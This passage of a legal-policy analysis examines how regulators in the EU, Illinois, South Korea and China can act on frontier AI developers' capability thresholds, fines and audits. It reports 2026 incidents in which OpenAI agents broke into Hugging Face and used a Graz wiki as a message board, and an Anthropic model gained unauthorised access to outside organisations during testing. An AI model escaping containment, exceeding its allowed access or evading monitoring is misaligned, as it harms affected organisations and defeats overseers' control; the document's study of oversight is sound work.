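The Commission's power to require mitigation under Article 93 of the AI Act probably does not let it directly order a developer to change a threshold. A safeguard such as a better filter reduces the risk from a model, whereas a threshold only determines when the developer must add safeguards. If a developer lowered a threshold from 80% to 60% and did nothing else, nobody would be safer. Article 93 also ties mitigation to the evaluation of a particular model, while a threshold applies to every model the developer builds.

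The Commission could reply that lowering a tier mitigates risk, because a tier set too high leaves dangerous models without safeguards. This argument is somewhat persuasive, especially if the evaluation showed that the tier itself had caused the problem. But Article 55 distinguishes between assessing risks and mitigating them. Point (b) of Article 93 mentions only mitigation, and a tier is mainly a tool for assessment.

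The Commission may not need to win this argument, because it can demand safeguards for a model if its evaluators find it dangerous at a score of 68%, even if the developer's framework starts the tier at 80%. But the developer could keep the 80% tier and apply it to its next model, and the Commission would then need a new evaluation.

A negotiated settlement could solve this problem, because the legal objection to imposing a change would hardly matter if the developer had proposed it. Before it requests a measure, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. A developer could, for example,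 offer to restore its 60% tier for all future models.

Both sides would have reasons to settle. The developer would avoid a formal finding against it, and the Commission would avoid a court case over what Article 93 permits. However, the Act does not clearly provide a fine for breaking a binding commitment, because Article 101 penalises failure to comply with a measure "requested" under Article 93, whereas the developer offers a commitment. The implementing regulation does allow the Commission to reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its commitment.

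### Fines and the right to reply

The Commission may fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer an information request properly, refusing access to a model, and failing to carry out a measure under Article 93. The same maximum applies to all four, although Christoph gives a lower maximum for withholding information or access. The first ground includes breaches of Article 55, so the Commission can fine a developer for inadequate mitigation even though point (a) of Article 93 does not let it order compliance with Article 55.

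The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. A company that set its tier at 80% based on careful research might avoid a fine even if later tests proved the research wrong. It could still have to add safeguards, because the Commission can request mitigation without finding that the company was at fault.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then gets access to the Commission's file and has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. If the Commission had used competitors' tiers to show that 80% was unusually high, the developer would probably see the competitors' documents only with trade secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read the full versions but could not share them with the developer.

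The March 2026 draft gave developers as little as 14 days to reply, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). After a public consultation, the Commission extended the minimum to 21 days but kept the 50-page limit. Uuk (2026) supported the draft on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, but asked for seven changes to make evaluations more rigorous and enforcement more effective.

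The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. An information request, a request for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts this period, up to a total of ten years. Time spent in court does not count.

### Stopping a model in an emergency

The implementing regulation contains one power that Articles 91 to 93 do not mention. In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. It must make a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This is the closest the EU comes to refusing permission for a release, but a developer may release a model unless the Commission intervenes.

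The power to block a release was already in the March draft and remained after the consultation. A developer could challenge its legal basis. Under EU law, an implementing act may fill in the details of a law but may not add essential elements to it. The AI Act authorised the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, and a developer could argue that a power to block a release is neither.

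The Commission has a fairly good argument that it can order interim measures, because Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model and interim measures would only let it act sooner. In the *Camera Care* case of 1980, the European Court of Justice held that the Commission had an implied power to order such measures in competition cases, although the regulation in force did not mention them. But that ruling concerned a different law, and developers would point out that legislators could easily have included the power in the AI Act if they had wanted it.

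### Courts, confidentiality and older models

A developer can challenge the Commission's binding decisions in the EU courts, but would have to comply in the meantime unless a judge agreed to suspend the decision. On complex technical questions, the courts usually look for clear errors rather than substitute their own view, which would help the Commission in a dispute about what a score of 68% means. For fines, however, the courts may decide for themselves what is appropriate, and cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

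The public may learn little about a case, because the Commission and its experts must protect trade secrets, including source code, and because a test result showing dangerous biological capabilities would be sensitive for security reasons. For example, the public might learn that a developer had added safeguards but not what the evaluators found.

According to the European Commission (2025), the Act applies only from 2 August 2027 to general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025. This gap is modest because developers have since released far more capable models.

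### Models that never leave the company

The Commission's power over models that a developer uses only internally is much less certain. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover such models even if the developer never releases them. It quotes OpenAI's report that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack.

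The wording of the Act mostly favours developers. It applies to companies that place general-purpose models "on the market", and its definition of such a model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before release. *当"未发布AI模型"进入法律视野* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, calls this a structural loophole, because legislators had finished products in mind while the models that escaped in 2026 were still in testing.

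In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a small group of mostly American companies. The Commission's formal powers did not yet apply, and it sought access for weeks without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. According to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, it was unclear whether the EU had any authority over Mythos, and Anthropic could probably rely on the exemption for research and testing.

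Pistillo (2025) sets out the case for coverage in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* but calls the question open. His main argument relies on recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Developers rarely use a bare model internally. They connect it to code, tools and computers, and Pistillo argues that this makes it part of a system. On his reading, a company that gave its staff an unreleased coding agent would have placed the model on the market.

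This argument has two difficulties. First, under the Act, "putting into service" for a company's own use means use in the Union, so an agent that might qualify when staff use it in Dublin might not if they use it only in San Francisco. Second, Recital 97 makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Developers would rely on this exception, but it may not help them much if the model writes the code for their next product. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers similarly treat a model used for essential internal processes as placed on the market.

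The exemption for scientific research may also be narrower than it looks, because it covers only models developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo compares this with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at making products. By that analogy, a model trained to study how deception arises could be exempt, but a model that helps build the company's next commercial model would not be. He concedes that scale is an unreliable test, because some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous.

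The purpose of the EU AI Act also suggests that it covers models that companies keep to themselves. It would be odd for a law on systemic risk to exempt the most capable models until companies released them. Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks from the "development" of their models, as well as from their release and use. A developer could answer that this duty begins only once a model is on the market, and that the developer must then look back at how the model was built.

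The Commission may also rely on companies' voluntary promises, though these do not extend its legal powers. In April 2026, Regnier said that Anthropic had committed to the Code and that the Code includes a duty to mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to ICT Business' *Anthropic and EC Discuss AI Models*.

The Commission probably has a good case that the AI Act covers a model that employees in the EU use every day to build products. Its case is weak for a model that engineers elsewhere are only testing, even if that model is more dangerous. It could argue that the testing exemption ends when agents reach the open internet, because Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. But OpenAI did not mean to test its agents on Hugging Face, and a court might not count an accident as testing in real-world conditions.

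A model awaiting release falls between these cases. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Developers must already notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, and its power to keep a model off the market would make little sense if it had to wait until release to evaluate it. Still, a developer could refuse access until release day and leave a court to decide whether the refusal was lawful.

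### From first letter to fine

In Variant 2 of the test case, the developer raises its biological tier from 60% to 80% two weeks before releasing a model that scored 68%. If the developer has signed the Code, confirms the new framework on a Monday and plans to release the model two weeks later, the AI Office receives the framework by the Monday in between, at least seven days before the release.

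The Office would do better to ask for the model's latest biological test score and the evidence behind the new tier, with a deadline of three days, than to send a long list of questions that the developer would need more than a week to answer. The Commission can question the developer about the change even if the developer objects that the Act does not yet apply to the new model, because the developer already sells other models under the same framework.

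If the answer arrived on Thursday, the Office would have one working day before the release weekend. It would know that the model scored 68% and that the old tier would have required safeguards. The Commission could order interim measures only if it believed that the release would probably break the law and could quickly cause serious harm. If the developer had sent a plausible new study, the Commission would almost certainly need more time to examine it. In that case, the model would go on sale on Monday, and the Office would receive the model report.

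The Office would next ask for the messages and drafts that show why the company changed the tier. If these showed that managers had acted because of the 68% score, the Commission would have good evidence of an intentional breach of Article 55. If the new study had prompted the change, the case would depend on whether the science supported it.

The Commission still could not demand safeguards under point (b) until the Office had evaluated the model. The Office would consult the AI Board, and the Commission would set the terms of access and perhaps appoint experts. If the tests showed that novices using the model did no better than novices without it, the Commission would have little reason to continue, but if those using the model completed dangerous steps far more often, it could claim a serious and substantiated concern.

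At that point the developer would be wise to negotiate, for example by offering to add the safeguards it had promised at 60% and to restore the old tier. The Commission could make both promises binding. If the developer refused, the Commission could demand the safeguards. Article 94 gives AI developers the procedural rights in the EU's product safety rules, which normally include at least ten working days to comment before an authority imposes a measure. If the developer still did nothing, the Commission could have the model restricted or withdrawn.

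A fine would require separate proceedings. The Commission could accuse the developer of breaching Article 55 when it released the model, of ignoring the demand for safeguards, or both. It would send the developer its preliminary findings, give it access to the file and wait at least 21 days for a reply. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine of €600 million. The Commission would have to consider the seriousness and length of the breach and the developer's commitments under the Code. The developer could then ask the Court to cancel the fine, but the Court could also raise it.

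## What the AI Office has done since August 2026

Since its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the AI Office has demanded information from dozens of companies, the first step in a process that can end in a fine. By early December the Commission had announced no Article 92 evaluation, no demand for safeguards under Article 93 and no fine, and nobody had reported that it had asked a developer to change a threshold.

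### The first requests

The Office sent its first formal requests on Monday 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, which fits Mätzler's date. Some accounts give a later date because the Commission confirmed the requests at its midday briefing on 1 September, as TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) notes.

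The safety questions went to developers of "the most advanced" models. Virkkunen did not say how many or which, but few companies build such models, so the number is probably small. Several accounts make the safety inquiry sound larger than it was by saying that the requests went to more than 30 companies. Euractiv gives that figure for the copyright questions, which the Commission sent to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright.

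The Commission's first requests may not have gone to the best-known providers. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some for months. Cornelißen reports that the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, likewise said the requests went mainly to companies without informal contact with the Office. In mid-September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

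The documents were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may leave a simple request unanswered, but it risks a fine if it answers falsely. To compel a reply, the Commission must adopt a formal decision. Euractiv describes a similar sequence for the AI Act, in which a company that doesn't reply gets a second request and risks a fine if it ignores that one too. Article 101 makes no such distinction, so the Office may have preferred to begin gently.

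### What the Office asked, and what it is not known to have asked

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions were mainly about how developers prevent people, or AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen summarised the topics as security, external evaluation and monitoring. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security by then included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

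These topics do not include the level of a systemic risk tier or the criteria a developer uses to decide that a risk is acceptable. However, the questionnaire is not public. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions on Article 55, so some of those questions may have covered tiers.

The Office may also have had little need to ask developers where their tiers lie, because it should already have the frameworks of signatories such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It would have more reason to ask a non-signatory such as Meta. If a developer left some of its reasoning out of its framework, the Office could ask for it in informal talks, which leave no public record.

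The reported questions would help only a little in the test case. An answer about external evaluation would show whether any outsider had confirmed the model's score of 68%. In Variant 3, an answer about monitoring might reveal that users were getting past the filter as easily as the testers had. But in Variant 2, the developer could answer every question on the three topics truthfully without mentioning that it had raised its tier from 60% to 80% two weeks before release.

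### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The German news agency dpa-AFX reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents that summer (*KI-Angriffe* (2026)). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the cases as an investigation.

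According to Constantin, relaying the Euronews report, both companies had already voluntarily given the Office documents, which it judged insufficient. The Office has not publicly explained what was missing, but its questions give some indication. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Office wanted more detail about the breaches and about whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

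A fuller list of the Commission's questions appeared in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report by the news site Rapporteur, in which a Commission spokesperson said the questions covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. It is unclear whether this was a second round of questions or a fuller description of the October ones.

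The question about changes to risk assessment is more closely related to capability thresholds than any other the Commission is known to have asked. OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework in August, so a complete answer from OpenAI would probably have to cover any threshold it changed. The Commission was asking what the companies had changed, but it had not told them that the old thresholds were wrong or that the new ones needed to be stricter.

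Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents that began in testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes an unnamed Commission official who told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase". The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and has an impact on the EU market. If the Office keeps to that position, it will be able to ask why a test environment failed only after a model has escaped. If a developer measured a dangerous ability badly but its model did not escape, the Office would not contact the developer until the model was released.

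### An incident report and a warning about recalls

Developers must also report serious incidents to the Office without being asked. On 5 September, OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report about it, but Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires developers to report "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership had known of the episode for weeks, according to press coverage that Cornelißen cites. A late report would be much easier for the Commission to prove than a poorly chosen tier, since it would mainly need to compare two dates.

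At the Commission's briefing on 11 September, a journalist asked Regnier about OpenAI's agents. "It is high time for these providers to get their house in order," he replied. He added that the Commission could evaluate models, demand that developers reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen points out that the Commission had not publicly mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents before.

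Regnier was listing what the law allows. He named no model and set no deadline, and the Commission had not begun the kind of evaluation a court would expect before a recall. The remark may still have had an effect, because a company has to take seriously even a small chance of losing the European market. The Commission made the same argument in October, when it said the Act was strong enough because developers face heavy fines "or even bans" (Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026)).

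### Testing by invitation

By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was evaluating both, according to Cornelißen. ENISA was not acting under Article 92, but it supports the Commission department to which the AI Office belongs, so the Office may learn from the results.

Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model before the Office's powers began, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe. The Commission had sought access in April but did not get it. A company that offers access can decide what to offer, which it could not do under Article 92. Tests that ENISA carries out by invitation would probably not count as the evaluation that point (b) of Article 93 requires, even if the results were alarming.

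The other route to an evaluation is a qualified alert from the scientific panel. On 9 October the European Commission called a special meeting of the panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, according to its page on the panel. The experts worried that leading companies were building increasingly powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews. The panel has not publicly issued a qualified alert, which would require more than general worries about the industry.

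### Staff and critics

The Office's small staff is one likely reason for its slow progress. Before the enforcement powers began, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. That group presumably overlaps with the evaluation unit, which Stan said had 36 people.

The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, according to Mätzler. It has also opened separate channels for complaints from the public, for companies that build on others' models, and for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel could matter most for thresholds. An employee who knows that managers raised a tier because of a test score could tell the Office which messages to request, and a narrow request takes far fewer staff than a broad one.

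According to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), Brando Benifei, who was a rapporteur for the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post" and urged the Office to use its powers more actively. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI did notify the EU of the attack under the AI Act, but it is unclear whether the notice came before the blog post. The Office also had a partial excuse, because in July 2026 it could not yet penalise developers for neglecting their duties, even though those duties had applied since August 2025.

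The Commission does not seem to have answered Benifei directly. Virkkunen said on 1 September that the Commission was ready to take every step necessary to make companies comply (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). In October she called the existing rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). She was defending the law, but Benifei had complained about how the Office uses it. The requests of 24 August were a better answer, at least to the charge of passivity.

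*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by early October the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In November, the think tank Pour Demain and two other organisations wrote to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they asked the Commission to follow its requests with the rest of its powers, including evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market.

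The letter's other complaint, which is more relevant to thresholds, is that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories argue that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results. If the AI Office cannot repeat a biological test, for example, it has to trust the developer's reported score of 68%.

### Formal investigations in preparation

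According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. But a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' replies.

Opening proceedings would move the Commission from asking questions to preparing a possible fine, but it would not immediately require either company to change anything. A settlement with binding commitments may be the most likely way for the EU to change a frontier developer's framework in 2027.

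The likely subject of the cases is also only loosely related to capability thresholds. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could argue this by examining only how the companies contained and monitored their agents.

It could also look at the tiers, because the Code requires every signatory to set them for loss of control and for large-scale cyberattacks. Suppose a company's framework had placed the model that escaped below both tiers and so required no extra containment. The Office would then have evidence from outside the laboratory that a model did serious damage at a level its developer had treated as safe. Variant 1 of the test case lacks such evidence. The company could reply that the test environment was at fault and the tier was sound. The Commission would have to decide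 between those explanations, and would be publicly judging a developer's threshold for the first time.

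## Illinois, South Korea and China: audits, corrective orders and permission before release

Illinois, South Korea and China have each enacted a power that California lacks. Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they did what they promised. South Korea's science minister can order a company to correct a breach of its safety duties. China's internet regulator decides before release whether the public may use a generative AI service.

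### Illinois: a compulsory audit from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The bill had passed the Senate by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must register with the state's emergency management agency. The duties to publish a framework, follow it and have it audited begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

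The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's cut-offs for computing power and revenue, and the ten topics that California requires a framework to cover. A developer must describe how it "approaches" defining its thresholds, but does not have to do so "in detail", which New York requires. The framework a developer already publishes for California would probably satisfy the Illinois act too.

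Illinois now has the only AI law in the United States that requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). California's legislators dropped a similar requirement from SB 53 in 2025. The Illinois auditor must have experience of working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer picks the auditor and may keep the same one indefinitely, which gives an auditor who wants to keep the work some reason to be lenient. DLA Piper notes that a federal discussion draft would have the government license auditors, whereas Illinois leaves the developer to find a competent one.

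### Adherence or adequacy

An auditor can check whether a developer did what its framework promised (an audit of adherence) or judge whether those promises were good enough (an audit of adequacy). If a restaurant's staff always followed a kitchen manual that set the cooking temperature for chicken at 50°C, which is too low to be safe, the restaurant would pass an audit of adherence but fail an audit of adequacy.

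Illinois law requires an "audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", and that section lets developers choose their own thresholds. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor may recommend improvements, but only to the policies and processes that ensure compliance. The auditor does not have to give an opinion on whether a threshold is too high.

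The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the audit covers those too, which brings the auditor closer to judging whether the threshold is adequate. If a developer's public claims about models below its threshold contradicted its own trials, the auditor should report the false statement, and readers would have good reason to doubt the threshold. An auditor might also reject a sham threshold, as California's Attorney General could try to do under the broad reading of "compliant", but would accept one that was only lenient.

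Auditors get access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted documents, though the developer may require them to work on its premises and may restrict their note-taking. Test records are clearly materials, so an auditor could discover that a developer measured 74% and reported 68%. It is less clear whether "materials" includes the model itself. If the model is not included, an auditor who suspected that a test was badly designed could not repeat it.

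State officials will see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. Officials may ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it. Yet the law exempts from public records requests any unredacted report "in the possession of" these officials, so legislators seem to have expected them to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit.

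Only the Illinois Attorney General can sue over a framework or an audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer violates the law if it fails to have an audit. The deviations described in a critical audit may also be violations, although receiving a critical audit is not itself one. Unlike California's Attorney General, Illinois's would have a written account of those deviations from an auditor who had seen the records.

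The law does not let any Illinois official order a developer to change its framework, and the agency has no general rule-making power like the one in section 1429 of New York's Act. A developer may instead comply by following a federal law or guidance document that the agency designates, if it requires equivalent audits. The White House accord under which six companies have voluntarily accepted outside auditors would probably not meet that condition.

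In the test case, the auditor should report a material deviation if the developer released its 68% model without the safeguards it had promised at 60%. If the threshold was 80% from the start, the auditor should report no deviation. If the developer raised the threshold two weeks before release, the auditor could read the internal messages to find out whether the published reason was true, but could not object to the new number. The weak filter would fail the audit only if the framework had promised something stronger than "appropriate" safeguards. The report could come late, because the law requires the developer to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the report.

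### South Korea: orders to correct a breach

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, puts safety duties directly on companies that provide an AI system meeting three criteria, rather than requiring them to publish a framework. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) lists the criteria as training compute of at least 10^26 operations, the use of state-of-the-art technology, and a level of risk that could broadly and significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. A system must meet all three, according to Digital Today. The risk criterion is somewhat circular, because a company may not know how dangerous its system is until it has done the assessment that the law requires only for dangerous systems.

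When Park wrote, no Korean model had reached the computing threshold, and only a few American models were forecast to exceed it. The duties therefore fell mainly on foreign companies. According to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, foreign companies above certain size limits must appoint a local representative, who submits their safety results to the government.

Article 32 requires a company to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI system's life, and to run a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety accidents. The company must submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The article does not mention capability thresholds, but a company that relies on them would presumably have to explain them in its submission.

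The minister also decides the "specific implementation methods" for these duties and publishes them in a notice. A draft covered risk assessment, mitigation, incident management and reporting deadlines, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The ministry has also issued a safety guideline, but Park finds the guideline's obligations "broad and ambiguous" and wants it made clearer.

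The ministry may open a fact-finding investigation if the minister learns of a suspected breach of the safety duty or receives a complaint about one. Article 40 then allows the minister to order the company to stop or correct the breach. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) adds that the ministry may suspend a service that threatens safety, and may fine companies that defy its orders or refuse inspections.

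To use such an order to lower a threshold from 80% to 60%, the minister would have to find that the company had failed to assess or mitigate a risk, and the Act does not specify how much mitigation is enough. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act does not specify this either, but the Korean minister could try to do so through the notice, for example by stating when a company must add safeguards. As worded, the Korean power may also be better suited to changing thresholds than the EU's power to demand mitigation, because a Korean order can correct any breach of the safety duty, including a poor assessment.

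South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), far lower than the EU's. A company with $500 million in annual revenue brings in that much in about 20 minutes, so a large developer would have much more reason to fear a suspension than a fine.

The ministry is not imposing fines for now. In December 2025 it rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves but promised to withhold penalties for a time (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The grace period lasts at least a year, until late January 2027 or later. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, described it as a period without investigations or sanctions. However, the ministry can still investigate deaths, human rights violations or national damage, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated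 content*.

No corrective order over a frontier model was known by early December 2026. MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* reports that the ministry has begun an early review of possible changes to the Act. A presidential council had already requested amendments, but according to Park's list, they mostly concern other parts of the law, such as who must protect whom when a company uses AI to hire staff.

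In the test case, the easily evaded filter would give the minister the strongest grounds for an order, because the company would have recognised a risk and barely reduced it. An 80% threshold would be harder to challenge, whether the company set it at the start or two weeks before release, because the minister would need evidence that a model scoring 68% was dangerous. Under its present policy, the ministry would probably not investigate any of these cases until someone had been hurt.

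### China: a pass mark before release

Chinese regulators can act before harm occurs. Park notes that China has no general AI law and instead regulates particular applications. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, govern chatbots and similar services.

Article 17 applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. It submits the assessment to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The Measures call this a filing, but it works much like a licence because the provider normally waits for the regulator to accept the filing before opening the service to the public. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had accepted 346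 services. An app that only uses an accepted model goes through a simpler local registration.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out what the assessment should contain. It took effect in November 2025 and largely keeps the pass marks from a 2024 technical document. The standard is formally voluntary, but a provider that ignored it would have little chance of getting its filing accepted.

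| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions that probe for prohibited content | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Harmless questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

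In China the state, not the developer, sets the pass mark, the sample size and the subjects the questions must cover, although the provider writes the questions. The requirement in the last row of the table, which penalises a model for being too cautious, also has no counterpart in the Western laws.

These marks measure a model's answers, not its capabilities. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Questions about weapons could come under terrorism or national security, but the 90% mark seems to apply to the whole sample. If 20 of the 1,000 questions concerned biological weapons, a model could give dangerous answers to all 20 and still pass.

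In September 2025 China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. It discusses catastrophic risks, including the loss of human control over AI and the use of AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends countermeasures but does not set a capability level at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI had proposed such "red lines" that July, but their framework is voluntary and has no official force. It is unconfirmed whether any national standard issued in 2026 has added such a threshold.

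The Measures also do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A model that escaped during internal testing, as OpenAI's did, would therefore never have reached the regulator. It is also unclear whether a company offers a service when it only publishes a model's weights for download, which is how many leading Chinese developers release their models.

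In the test case, the developer's own threshold would make no difference in China. The 68% score on biological skill is not one of the marks the regulator uses, so it could accept the model under any of the three variants, or reject it over its answers about politics. Even the weak filter might score well, because it blocks plainly worded requests and the provider writes the test questions.

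## Influence without legal power: government testing bodies and voluntary accords

The EU's AI Office has a legal right to test frontier models but had announced no such test by early December 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, NIST, has no such right and relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

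AI safety institutes are government bodies that test and study advanced models, usually without power to give orders. The best known are CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which both had "AI Safety Institute" in their names until 2025. Developers have strengthened their safeguards several times because of the two institutes' findings, but nobody has publicly reported that either institute caused a developer to change a capability threshold.

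### How a body without powers can affect a decision

Early access matters mainly because of timing. A developer that learns of a weak filter a month before release can fix it quietly, but one that learns afterwards has to explain why it released the model. In Variant 3 of the test case, where testers get past the only filter by rephrasing their requests, an institute would probably find the problem quickly. The institute could not block the release, but a developer that went ahead anyway would struggle to argue in a California court that it had called the filter effective in good faith.

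Institutes also publish test methods and guidance. CAISI, for example, asked companies and researchers how to develop and deploy AI agents securely, in NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*. Such guidance isn't binding, but it can gain force through another government's law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, and the EU's Code requires frameworks to be state-of-the-art. If an institute recommended a threshold of 60% on a good biological test, a developer with an 80% threshold would need to explain the difference to EU regulators.

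A company may also ask officials for private advice on a draft framework. An official could persuade the company to lower a threshold from 80% to 60%, and the public would see only the 60%. This makes private advice the hardest kind of influence to study, and it may be the most important for thresholds.

Governments also know things that companies do not. Much of what is known about nuclear weapons is secret, so a developer cannot easily tell whether its model's answer would help someone build one. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, on a classifier that detects such misuse. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* says the company already runs the classifier on conversations with Claude and that early data suggest it works well.

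Secret government knowledge could also inform a threshold. A government scientist may know that the step a model scores 65% on helping with is the one where most amateurs fail. The developer could then lower its threshold, though it might be unable to publish the reason.

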